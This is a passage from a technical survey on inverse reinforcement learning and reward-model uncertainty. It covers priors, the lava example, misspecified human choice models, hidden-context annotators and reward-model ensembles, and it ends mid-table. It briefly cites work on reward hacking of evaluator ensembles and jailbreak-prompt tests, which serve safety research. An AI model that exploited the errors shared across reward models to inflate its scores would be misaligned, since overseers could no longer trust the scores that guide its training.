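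Non-identifiability is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. Potential shaping changes every policy's return from a given start by the same amount, so it does not affect regret in the environment where the learner watched the person. Non-identifiability is riskier when the environment changes. Suppose an action succeeds half the time in a simulator. Rewards of 4 for success and −2 for failure average 1, and so do rewards of 1 for both, so the person's choices cannot distinguish them. If the action fails 90% of the time in reality, the averages become −1.4 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities change, its average reward in the new environment could be any number. The proof requires rewards that can depend on the outcome as well as on the state and action.

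### When a second environment helps

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, measured the ambiguity for a choice model close to Boltzmann's, in which the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. If rewards depend on both state and action, an environment with n states and k actions has nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so they provide only n(k − 1) independent numbers. On a 64-square grid with four actions, that leaves 64 of the 256 rewards undetermined. Any set of state values fits the behaviour, and each set implies a different reward function. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions.

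Cao and colleagues also prove that watching people with the same rewards in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors, usually determines the rewards up to a constant. If the woman's γ were 0.5, she would leave the kitchen 73% of the time under the first reward function and 99.99% under the second, so a few observations would distinguish them. At a γ of 0.89, the figures are 86% and 88%, and it would take around 900 observations. Cao and colleagues warn that when the two environments are too alike, small errors in the estimated behaviour become large errors in the rewards. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that using two environments fails completely exactly when shaping by one potential in the first and another in the second can produce the same reward function.

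### What the posterior does where the data are silent

Split a reward function into a part u that affects the data and a part v that does not. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(u, v \mid D) \propto P(D \mid u)\,P(u)\,P(v \mid u) \quad\Rightarrow\quad P(v \mid u, D) = P(v \mid u)$$

Data can change beliefs about v only through a link between u and v that the prior already contains. In the garden, suppose the rewards for the path and the lawn have independent normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Thousands of trips from the gate show that the path's reward is higher by 1, but the sum of the two rewards keeps its prior distribution. The posterior for the lawn's reward settles at a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and further trips will not narrow it.

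Researchers often remove the ambiguity by assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes such normalisations from econometrics and machine learning. For example, fixing the path's reward at 0 puts the lawn's at exactly −1. This is a prior with zero width in the undetectable direction, so the resulting certainty isn't based on evidence.

### The usual priors

Ramachandran and Amir suggested five priors and gave a reason for each.

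| Prior | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Uniform over a fixed range | The designer knows nothing else about the rewards |
| Normal (Gaussian) or Laplace, centred on zero | Most states have negligible rewards |
| Beta, with peaks at both ends of the range | The task has a few valuable goals and low rewards elsewhere |
| Ising | Neighbouring states tend to have similar rewards |

The Beta prior doesn't match the reason given for it. It is symmetric, so it makes a state's reward as likely to be near the top of the range as near the bottom.

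The first four treat each state's reward as independent of the others. The Ising prior, which comes from the physics of magnets, links them:

$$P(R) \propto \exp\Big(-J \sum_{\text{neighbours } s,s'} R(s)R(s') - H\sum_s R(s)\Big)$$

When J is negative, neighbours tend to have similar rewards, and H shifts all rewards up or down. Ramachandran and Amir tested the Ising prior on adventure games in which an agent searches a dungeon for treasure. A state records facts such as the agent's position and whether a door is locked, and neighbouring states differ in one fact. Once the agent has the treasure, the door no longer matters, so two states that differ only in whether it is locked should have similar rewards. The Ising prior gave estimates clearly closer to the true rewards than the uniform and normal priors. The comparison measured the error of the estimates, so it provides no evidence about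 the width of the posterior.

Methods with no explicit prior can still have an implicit one. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an early non-Bayesian algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior. Choi and Kim showed that five others also return the most probable reward function under some prior, which is normal for one and uniform for the other four.

Limiting the range of rewards can also change a prior more than the designer intends. Choi and Kim give an example with five states in a row and two unknown rewards, whose true values are 0.1 and 1. The priors are normal with those means and a standard deviation of 1, but the rewards must lie between 0 and 1. Even after the learner has seen the optimal action in every state, the action that is optimal under its posterior mean is wrong in one of them. Choi and Kim blame the use of the mean, since the prior was centred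 on the truth. But cutting the distributions off at 0 and 1 moves their means to 0.47 and 0.54, so the prior is probably part of the cause.

### Why no prior is neutral

Even a uniform prior meant to express ignorance depends on which quantity the designer makes uniform. If the penalty for crossing a lawn is uniform between 0 and 10, it has a 10% chance of being below 1. If the penalty's logarithm is uniform instead, with the penalty between 0.01 and 10, the chance is 67%.

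Being neutral about rewards is also different from being neutral about behaviour. Suppose the left turn at a fork leads to one prize and the right turn leads to a choice of two, all equally far away, with values drawn independently from the same uniform distribution. The best prize is then on the right two times out of three. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that the standard uniform prior generally favours some policies over others in this way, and proposes priors that make all policies equally likely. A designer would still have to defend the choice to be neutral about policies instead of rewards.

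Removing the limits on reward values doesn't work either. Ramachandran and Amir suggested a flat prior over all real numbers for designers who do not want to set a range. Lazzati and Metelli point out that the set of reward functions that fit the behaviour is unbounded, so the total probability under a flat prior would be infinite.

A worse problem arises when the true reward function is not among the candidates. Bayes' rule multiplies by the prior, so a candidate with zero prior probability keeps zero probability whatever the data. Suppose the person at the gate minds only wet grass, with a reward of −2 for crossing it and 0 for crossing dry grass. The grass is wet on half of the days, and the learner has no feature for wetness. With β at 2 and the lawn's reward discounted by 0.9, as before, the person takes the path on 97% of wet days and 50% of dry ones, or 74% of trips overall. As the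 learner sees more trips, it becomes more confident that the lawn's reward is about −0.57, which is wrong on both wet and dry days.

### The lava example

The same questions arise when a designer writes the reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target while keeping off the grass. She has only grass and dirt in mind, so the reward she writes gives no useful information about lava, which the robot meets after deployment.

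The robot assumes that Alice chose weights that produce good behaviour in the training environment. If φ̃ is the list of average feature totals that her weights w̃ produce there, the posterior for the true weights w is

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where Z(w) adds up the same exponential over all the weights she could have written, and β measures how good she is at designing rewards. The training environment has no lava, so the lava total is zero whatever she writes. The lava weight therefore drops out of both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight is exactly the prior.

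The shape of the prior then decides how much the robot fears lava. These three priors all have mean 0 and variance 1:

| Prior | 5th percentile | Chance of a weight below −4 | Average of the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | −1.56 | 0 | −1.73 |
| Normal | −1.64 | 0.003% | −3.37 |
| Laplace | −1.63 | 0.17% | −5.10 |

A safety rule based on the 5th percentile would give almost the same result under the normal and Laplace priors. But the Laplace prior makes a disastrous value below −4 about 55 times more likely, and training data without lava can't provide evidence for one prior over the other.

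Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the approach on grid maps with no lava in training and 5% lava in the test, and counted how often the robot entered lava. In two versions, the robot had simple terrain indicators. Alice had left lava out of her reward in one, and in the other, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about lava. A robot that followed the written reward literally often entered the lava, while a cautious robot that used the posterior and planned for the worst case reliably avoided it. In two harder versions, the robot saw only 50 noisy numbers per square. The cautious robot did about as well when Alice's reward was a linear function of those numbers. When the reward depended on a classifier that knew only grass, dirt and target, all the methods did much worse, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

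These results show that wide uncertainty plus caution keeps a robot off unfamiliar ground, but not that the uncertainty had the right width, because the score ignored the cost of detours. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The robot judged each square by the worst of a set of sampled weights, so its caution also depended on the number of samples. With a standard normal prior, the lowest of 10 samples averages −1.5 and the lowest of 1,000 averages −3.2.

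Another weakness of worst-case planning, discussed in their appendix, is that the choice of action can depend on where each reward function's zero is set, which the robot cannot infer from behaviour. Suppose action A is better than action B by 3 under one reward function and worse by 1 under another. If B always counts as 0, A has a worst case of −1, so the robot picks B. If A always counts as 0, B has a worst case of −3, so the robot picks A. In their tests, giving the average behaviour from training a reward of zero worked best.

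### Preferences or irrationality?

So far we have assumed that the learner knows how rewards lead to choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and look for pairs of a planner and a reward function that produce a person's behaviour.

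Any reward function can explain a person's behaviour if it is paired with the right planner, the rule that turns rewards into actions. Someone who takes a path instead of crossing a lawn may dislike the lawn and choose sensibly, may love the lawn and always choose the worst option, or may have no preferences and follow a habit. Watching the person in more environments does not help, because a planner can produce any behaviour in any environment. For any policy a robot adopts, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy at least half the maximum possible regret.

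The obvious answer is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and give two reasons why this fails:

1. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the person's behaviour. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into the habit explanation, which is therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation possible.
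2. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and also takes only a few instructions. If it takes five extra bits, a simplicity prior favours the true reward function over its exact opposite by only 32 to 1, and no amount of observation improves those odds.

They also argue that the explanation people would accept as reasonable is much longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify every bias and its strength. They support this conjecture with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, but they do not prove it.

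One objection is that program length depends on the programming language, and in some language the reasonable explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and limit their claim to languages in which operations such as reversing a reward function are short. But we would have to know which explanation is reasonable before we could choose a language to favour it.

Another objection is that people infer each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. The Boltzmann model already assumes that β is positive. In a comparison between two answers, only this assumption rules out the reversed rewards, because reversing the sign of both β and the rewards changes no probability. The assumption is very reasonable, so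 the argument is a poor reason to give up on learning rewards. It does give good reason to doubt that more data and a general preference for simplicity will be enough.

### Learning, varying and testing the prior

A designer could learn the prior from data on other people or tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) trains a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards, and proves that with unlimited data the model converges to the best estimate the behaviour allows. The proof assumes the examples cover the cases where the model will be used, and someone has to supply the true rewards.

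Data from other people constrain a prior's width better than its tail. Measuring the lava weights of 50 people would give the standard deviation to within about 10%. But under the Laplace prior above, we would need to measure about 570 people to expect one weight below −4.

Another option is to keep every reward function that fits the demonstrations. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) builds such a set from several imperfect demonstrators, each of whom rules out some candidates. A system can then plan for the worst member of the set, but Lazzati and Metelli note that this can be too cautious, is hard to compute, and requires a limit on the rewards, the effect of which is unclear. A compromise is to use several priors. Suppose a robot may cross lava only if the average of the worst 0.1% of cases is above −4. It may cross under the uniform and normal priors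 but not under the Laplace prior, so it should ask Alice, whose answer would be the first real evidence about lava.

Choi and Kim ran Bayesian IRL on grids using both a uniform prior and the normal prior that had generated the true weights. Other papers could report sensitivity to the prior with a similar comparison.

| Grid | Unknown weights | Weight error, uniform prior | Weight error, true prior | Policy's loss of value, uniform prior | Policy's loss of value, true prior |
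|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24×24 | 36 | 3.27 | 0.86 | 1.38 | 2.21 |
| 24×24 | 144 | 5.67 | 1.36 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| 32×32 | 64 | 3.78 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 32×32 | 256 | 7.89 | 1.71 | 2.24 | 0.90 |

The uniform prior made the weight errors about four times as large, which is worse than guessing zero for every weight. This is probably because the demonstrations came from an optimal expert, whose behaviour carries no information about scale, so the estimates took their scale from the prior. Yet the uniform prior led to the better policy in two of the four cases. A user who checked only the policies, in the environment that supplied the demonstrations, would have concluded that the prior hardly mattered.

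A sensitivity check should therefore target the quantity that the decision uses. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes that the data can determine this quantity even when they do not determine the reward function, as long as every reward function that fits the data gives the quantity the same value. For other quantities, a posterior about as wide as the prior is a simple warning sign.

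A user can try a second prior without rerunning the sampler by reweighting the existing samples by the ratio of the two priors. But reweighting cannot recover cases that the first prior made too rare to sample. On average, only 0.3 of every 10,000 lava weights drawn from the normal prior are below −4, so a user who switched to the Laplace prior would usually have no disasters to reweight.

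## What if the assumed model of human choice is wrong?

A learner with the right prior and a perfect sampler will still become certain of the wrong reward if its model of how people turn rewards into choices is wrong. Suppose a person chooses between the same two options 10,000 times and picks the better one 88% of the time. The Boltzmann model gives that choice a probability of σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between the two rewards. The data fix the product βΔ at log(0.88/0.12), or about 2, and the learner divides by β to get the gap. If it assumes a β of 2 when the person's β is really 1, it infers a gap of 1 instead of the true gap of 2.

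| Choices observed | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| 25 | 0.39 to 1.60 |
| 100 | 0.69 to 1.30 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

None of these intervals contains the true gap, and more data only narrow them around the wrong value. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves the general result that, when no candidate is right, the posterior concentrates on the candidates whose predictions are closest in KL divergence to the true distribution of the data. In this example the divergence is zero, because a gap of 1 with a β of 2 predicts the 88% perfectly, so no test on further choices between these options could reveal the mistake.

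Statisticians who study wrong models often accept a weaker kind of calibration. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) calls intervals well calibrated if they contain the best-fitting value at the stated rate, which here means containing 1 instead of 2. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) warns that the coverage of ordinary posteriors can be arbitrarily far from the stated level, even by this weaker standard. For example, if the 10,000 choices came from 2,500 people who each answered four times and never changed their minds, the data would contain only 2,500 independent answers. A 95% interval would then be half as wide as it should be and would contain the best-fitting value 67% of the time.

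A constant error in β only rescales the rewards, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies or the order of the two options. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the demonstrator's apparent loss from acting on the rescaled reward grows at most with the square of the relative error in β, so the loss from a 10% error is small. But decisions that depend on the size of rewards still go wrong. For example, halving every reward halves Brown and Niekum's bound on regret and affects language model training in the same way as doubling τ.

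### When β differs between choices

The mildest error is a wrong value for a single β shared by all comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets β vary between comparisons, because some differences are harder to notice than others. In one example, answers A, B and C have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, but they often miss what is good about A.

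| Comparison | True gap | β | Annotators who choose the better answer | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

Most choices favor the better option in every pair, yet the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives B a reward 0.12 higher than A's. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the posterior standard deviation of that difference is 0.017, so the posterior puts almost all of its probability on the wrong order.

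In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds of A over C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C. Here the log odds of A over C are 0.4, but the other two add up to 2.4. No set of rewards fits these odds exactly, so the fitted model ranks the answers by their average share of wins. It puts B above A, because B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%.

Differences in β of this size do occur. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing could measure each person's β directly. It ranged from 0.45 to 2.70. When one bar was one step closer to the target than the other, the least sensitive person would be right 61% of the time and the most sensitive 94%.

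The evidence from language models is weaker. Xing tested 15,001 votes on 32 models from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers, and rejected the hypothesis that giving each model a single score could explain them (p = 0.008). The misfit was small (0.0034 bits per comparison), and part of it was sampling noise. The votes also came from many users and prompts, and pooling them could produce the same pattern even if attention did not vary.

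### How much error can a learner tolerate?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which mistaken assumptions about a demonstrator are harmless when data are unlimited. They considered two standards for the learned reward function: having the same optimal policies as the true one, and ranking all policies in the same order.

| Assumed choice model | Deviations that leave the optimal policies right | Deviations that leave the order of all policies right |
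|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| Perfect optimality | None | None |
| Maximal causal entropy (the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour) | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The first row relies on Skalse and Abate's assumption that the learner's model can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour exactly. A reward function with a separate value for every transition can do this for any set of action probabilities in which every action sometimes occurs. The assumption fails in Xing's example, where people chose the better answer most often and the learner still got the order wrong, because three rewards can't reproduce every set of three comparison probabilities. A reward function with only a few features would have the same trouble with demonstrations.

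None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate measure the resulting error as a distance between reward functions, which is 0 if both put all policies in the same order, 1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. They prove that however small the error in the discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5.

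The proof uses large rewards that nearly cancel. Suppose a person can go straight to a door for a return of 0, or through an orchard with a reward of u on entering and v on leaving. With a discount factor of γ, the orchard route is worth u + γv. The person's γ is 0.9, but the learner assumes 0.89. From the person's choices, the learner works out that the orchard route is worth 0.9, so any u and v with u + 0.89v = 0.9 will fit. At the person's real discount factor, the route is then worth 0.9 + 0.01v. If the learner settles on a v of −200 and a u of 178.9, the route is worth −1.1, and a planner using the right discount factor would avoid the orchard. But if all rewards lie between −10 and 10, the value is off by at most 0.1.

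A learner that is wrong about what actions do has the same problem. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, the demonstrator walks on a slippery grid, where a step to the right goes right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. The learner assumes every step goes where the demonstrator intends. One reward function might give 1 for all three outcomes, and another −1 for a straight step and 2 for each diagonal one. Both average 1 on the slippery grid, so they explain the same behaviour, but on the grid the learner imagines, their best policies go in opposite directions.

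Skalse and Abate also prove that for any continuous choice model, including Boltzmann's, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can reverse the inferred order of policies. For example, at a β of 2, a person who prefers one option by 0.01 chooses it 50.5% of the time, and a person with the opposite preference chooses it 49.5%. Ruling out reward functions that are close to zero everywhere does not help, because adding a large constant to every reward moves them all away from zero without changing any choice.

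### Why another analysis is more optimistic

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) begins with a similar worst case. If actions are continuous, then for any data set there can be a demonstrator who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, but whose reward is far from the one the learner infers. This demonstrator departs from the assumed behaviour at precisely the actions in the data set. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because real people's biases would not line up with the data in this way.

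They then prove a bound under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further must not make the action more likely again. If θ* is the true reward parameter, θ̃ the inferred one, π* the person's policy and π̃ the assumed one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

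where c measures how sharply the log-probabilities curve. The squared error is at most proportional to the error in the choice model, so a better model gives a better guarantee.

The guarantee is weaker when c is smaller. In the opening example, the divergence between the true choice model and the assumed one is 0.13. If the learner considers gaps of up to 2, c is 0.07 and the squared error can be at most 3.7. The actual squared error is 1. If the learner considers gaps of up to 5, choices become nearly certain and provide little information about the size of the gap, so c is much smaller and the bound rises to about 1,400.

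Hong and colleagues also tested simulated people with realistic biases. In three grids, the demonstrator underestimated the chance of slipping or put too much weight on immediate rewards, and the learner had to infer the reward for reaching the goal. In Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, small errors in the choice model led to small errors in the inferred reward.

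To test with real behaviour, they trained a policy to imitate ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow for gravity. The reward error fell as they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this policy. These results are encouraging, but each task had only one unknown number, which leaves little room for different reward functions to explain the same behaviour. In a more general setting, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) shows that if all we know about demonstrators is that their average regret shrinks towards zero as they learn, their behaviour reveals only their preferred action in each state.

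Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measures error. Skalse and Abate's distance ignores scale, so a wrong β counts as no error, while two opposite preferences are as far apart as possible, even if both are tiny and little is at stake. Hong and colleagues use the squared distance between reward parameters, so a wrong β counts as an error even though it doesn't change how policies rank. Skalse and Abate object that this distance can be tiny even when two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders.

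The papers also make different assumptions about which rewards are possible. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify one reward function and that rewards are bounded, which excludes examples like the orchard with a v of −200. They can therefore bound the effect of a wrong discount factor, but the bound is loose. With four actions, rewards of up to 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound on the divergence is 7.3. That is about five times the divergence between a person who always makes the same choice and a model that gives every action equal probability. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards can prevent the learner from failing, provided the true reward is still among them. A good prior can therefore protect against some errors in the choice model.

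Even the optimistic result does not guarantee calibration. An error in the choice model shifts the estimate by a fixed amount, while the posterior keeps narrowing as choices accumulate. If β is really 1.9 and the learner assumes 2, its estimate of the gap in the opening example is only 5% too low. This is accurate enough for most purposes, but after about 3,300 choices the true gap will typically be outside the 95% interval.

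### Annotators who want different things

Reward models usually learn from many annotators, without data on who gave which label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean information, such as the annotator's identity, that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users are too well off to need information about a grant for low-income students.

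Suppose 80% of users value other content at 1 and the grant information at 0, while 20% value the grant information at 20 and other content at 0. On average, the grant information is worth 4 and the other content 0.8. But users choose the other content in 80% of comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model estimates its reward to be 1.39 higher. After 10,000 comparisons, the 95% interval for this gap runs from 1.34 to 1.44, which excludes the true average gap of 0.8 − 4 = −3.2.

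Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning with hidden context ranks alternatives by their average share of wins, a voting rule known as the Borda count. This ranking matches the order of average utilities if the hidden variation is independent and has the same distribution for every alternative. But no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

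Their remedy, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a distribution of scores that reflects disagreement between annotators, not epistemic uncertainty. They tested it on a data set in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1% of jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. A distributional model that judged each answer by a low quantile of its scores did so on 13.4%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. The method does not require labels showing which annotators judged which quality.

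Pairwise comparisons can't always show how people disagree. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. In another population, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. If each person compares only one pair, both populations split evenly on every pair. But a designer who wants an answer that nobody ranks last should choose B for the first population and A for the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that, in general, identifying a mixture of preferences requires rankings of at least three answers.

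*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) assumes that all annotators share one reward function but have different values of β, which depend on features such as age and experience with language models. The method learns the rewards and the effects of these features together, and widens the intervals for the rewards to account for uncertainty in β. To separate the rewards from these effects, it fixes the effect of one feature in advance, so the unit of reward is set by convention.

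In simulations with up to 600 comparisons, Liu and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true reward in 92% to 95% of cases. The simulated people followed the assumed model, so this tested only the computation. Liu and colleagues then applied the method to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a data set with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. The method estimated that people aged 55 to 64 were more rational than the baseline group, and that people unsure whether they had used language models were less rational. But under this model, a group whose tastes differ from the majority's will also look less rational, because its choices fit the shared reward function less well.

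They also make a mistake in their intervals for the difference between two answers' rewards. They treat the two rewards' errors as independent because the answers come from different language models, but both estimates use the same learned weights, so the errors are correlated. For similar answers, most of the error should cancel, so the intervals will be too wide.

### Remedies and their limits

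A learner can treat β as unknown, but if the only information about β in the opening example is that it lies between 0.5 and 4, the gap could also be anywhere from 0.5 to 4, no matter how many choices are observed. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) estimates β in a separate phase, by asking people to make choices under a reward function they are given. Suppose 100 such choices put β at 1, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 1.44. The gap then lies between about 1.4 and 3.6. This interval is far wider than 0.97 to 1.03, but it contains the true gap. The method assumes that people choose as carefully in the real task as in the separate phase.

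If designers have to guess β, a low guess seems safer. Bajgar and colleagues found that QVIRL did better when β slightly understated the demonstrator's rationality than when β overstated it, especially with little data. This fits Brown and Niekum's results, in which regret bounds failed when β was too high.

More flexible models have their own ambiguities. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) lowers β for comparisons that a cognitive bias has probably affected, which requires a way to recognise those comparisons. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) gives each annotator a trust parameter, which is negative for people who systematically choose the worse option. Reversing the sign of every reward and every trust parameter leaves the predictions unchanged, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, so the designer still has to make an assumption, such as that most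 annotators mean well.

Tempering a posterior means raising the likelihood to a power below 1, as if there were less data. A power of one quarter would correct the interval for the people who each answered four times. But tempering does not move the centre of the posterior. The interval around 1 would include the true gap of 2 only if the learner counted its 10,000 choices as about nine, and the data would contain no evidence for doing so.

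Checking predictions against held-out choices can expose some errors, if the check is detailed enough. In Xing's example with three answers, every Bradley-Terry prediction is wrong by 13 percentage points. But the predictions for A over C and B over C, at 73% and 75%, would normally fall into the same bin. One is too high and the other too low, so their errors cancel and the ECE is only 0.04. Comparing predicted and observed frequencies for each pair would reveal the problem. For language models, this would mean collecting many labels for the same pairs of answers, ideally with a record of who gave them.

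A constant error in β would pass even that test, so detecting it takes evidence other than the choices, and response times might provide it. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. Xing found that a single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap, while the response time carried some. Annotation platforms typically record response times, but nobody knows yet whether they are as informative when people compare long answers from a language model.

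## Do reward models in an ensemble make different mistakes?

A wrong model of human choice misleads every reward model trained with it in the same way. An ensemble can't reveal such a mistake, because its measure of uncertainty is the disagreement between its members. Suppose each member's error on an answer is the sum of a part c that all members share and an independent part u of its own. With K members, the ensemble's variance estimate σ̂² and its average error ē then satisfy

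$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2] = \mathrm{Var}(u), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{K}$$

The variance estimate leaves out the error that members share, and averaging their scores does not reduce that error. Suppose the shared error c has a standard deviation of 2 and each member's own error u has a standard deviation of 0.5. The members' scores will have a spread of about 0.5, but their average will typically be wrong by about 2, whether the ensemble has five members or a hundred.

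Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the scores alone cannot determine c, the error that all members share. If an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be the same. Measuring the shared error therefore requires evidence from outside the ensemble.

### How developers make members differ

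| What varies between members | What they still share |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed (the order of the comparisons, the starting weights of the scoring layer) | The pretrained model, the comparisons and the annotators |
| Sample of comparisons | The pretrained model, the annotators and the kinds of prompt |
| LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) | All the original weights, and usually the comparisons |
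| Heads (final scoring layers) on a frozen network | The whole network below the head, and usually the comparisons |
| Pretraining seed (the starting weights, the sample of text) | The architecture, the source of the text and the comparisons |
| Base model | The comparisons, and probably much of the pretraining text |

Resampling usually means drawing as many comparisons as the data set contains, with replacement, so each member sees about 63% of them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each of the language model's weight matrices fixed and adds the product BA of two thin matrices. Training changes only A and B, so it takes fewer computing resources. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained only 1.25% of the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter model. But A starts with random values and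 B with zeros, so BA starts at zero and all the adapted networks start out identical.

Reward models that are separate heads on one frozen network have even more in common. If the network represents two answers identically, each head must give both the same score, even if one answer is much better.

### The first direct test

Gleave and Irving suggested in 2022 that reward ensembles disagree too little because their members come from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). Copies of the same size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, continuing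 a conversation helpfully, and summarising news articles without factual errors. This gave 25 reward models per task and size.

On held-out data similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The researchers then used the models for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The differences between models were much larger here. A 3-billion-parameter model gave random summaries an average reward of 0.67, and gave its picks from sets of 64 an average of 2.88. Models from the same pretraining run gave those picks 2.63 on average, and models from other runs gave them 2.35.

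| Reward models compared, on Reddit summaries | Same pretraining run | Different pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gain in reward that the other model confirms (3 billion) | 89% | 76% |
| Same choice from 64 summaries (220 million) | 59% | 30% |
| Same choice from 64 summaries (770 million) | 55% | 26% |
| Same choice from 64 summaries (3 billion) | 43% | 26% |

An ensemble that varies only the fine-tuning seed therefore misses much of the disagreement that varying the pretraining seed brings out. Ensembles of five models that differed in pretraining also selected better answers. To measure this, the researchers counted how often a larger reward model with 11 billion parameters preferred the selected answer to one from the original language model:

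| Reward used for selection (3-billion-parameter models) | Summaries, best of 64 | Conversation, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Average of five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Average of five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The larger model was trained on the same comparisons, so it may share some of the errors. But ensembles also did better than single models on both tasks when evaluated by a separate language model, PaLM 2. In the same evaluation, pretraining ensembles were significantly better than fine-tuning ensembles only on summaries.

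Most of this benefit came from averaging rather than from using the disagreement. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting one standard deviation of the members' scores from their average. For the pretraining ensembles in the table, this lowered the figures slightly, to 89.5% and 79.7%. They tested no other multiple of the standard deviation, so a tuned penalty might do better.

Ensembles helped more when the researchers trained a language model against the reward, which moves its answers further from the training data. These are the results for conversation with the smallest reward models, as scored by the larger model:

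| Reward used for training | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
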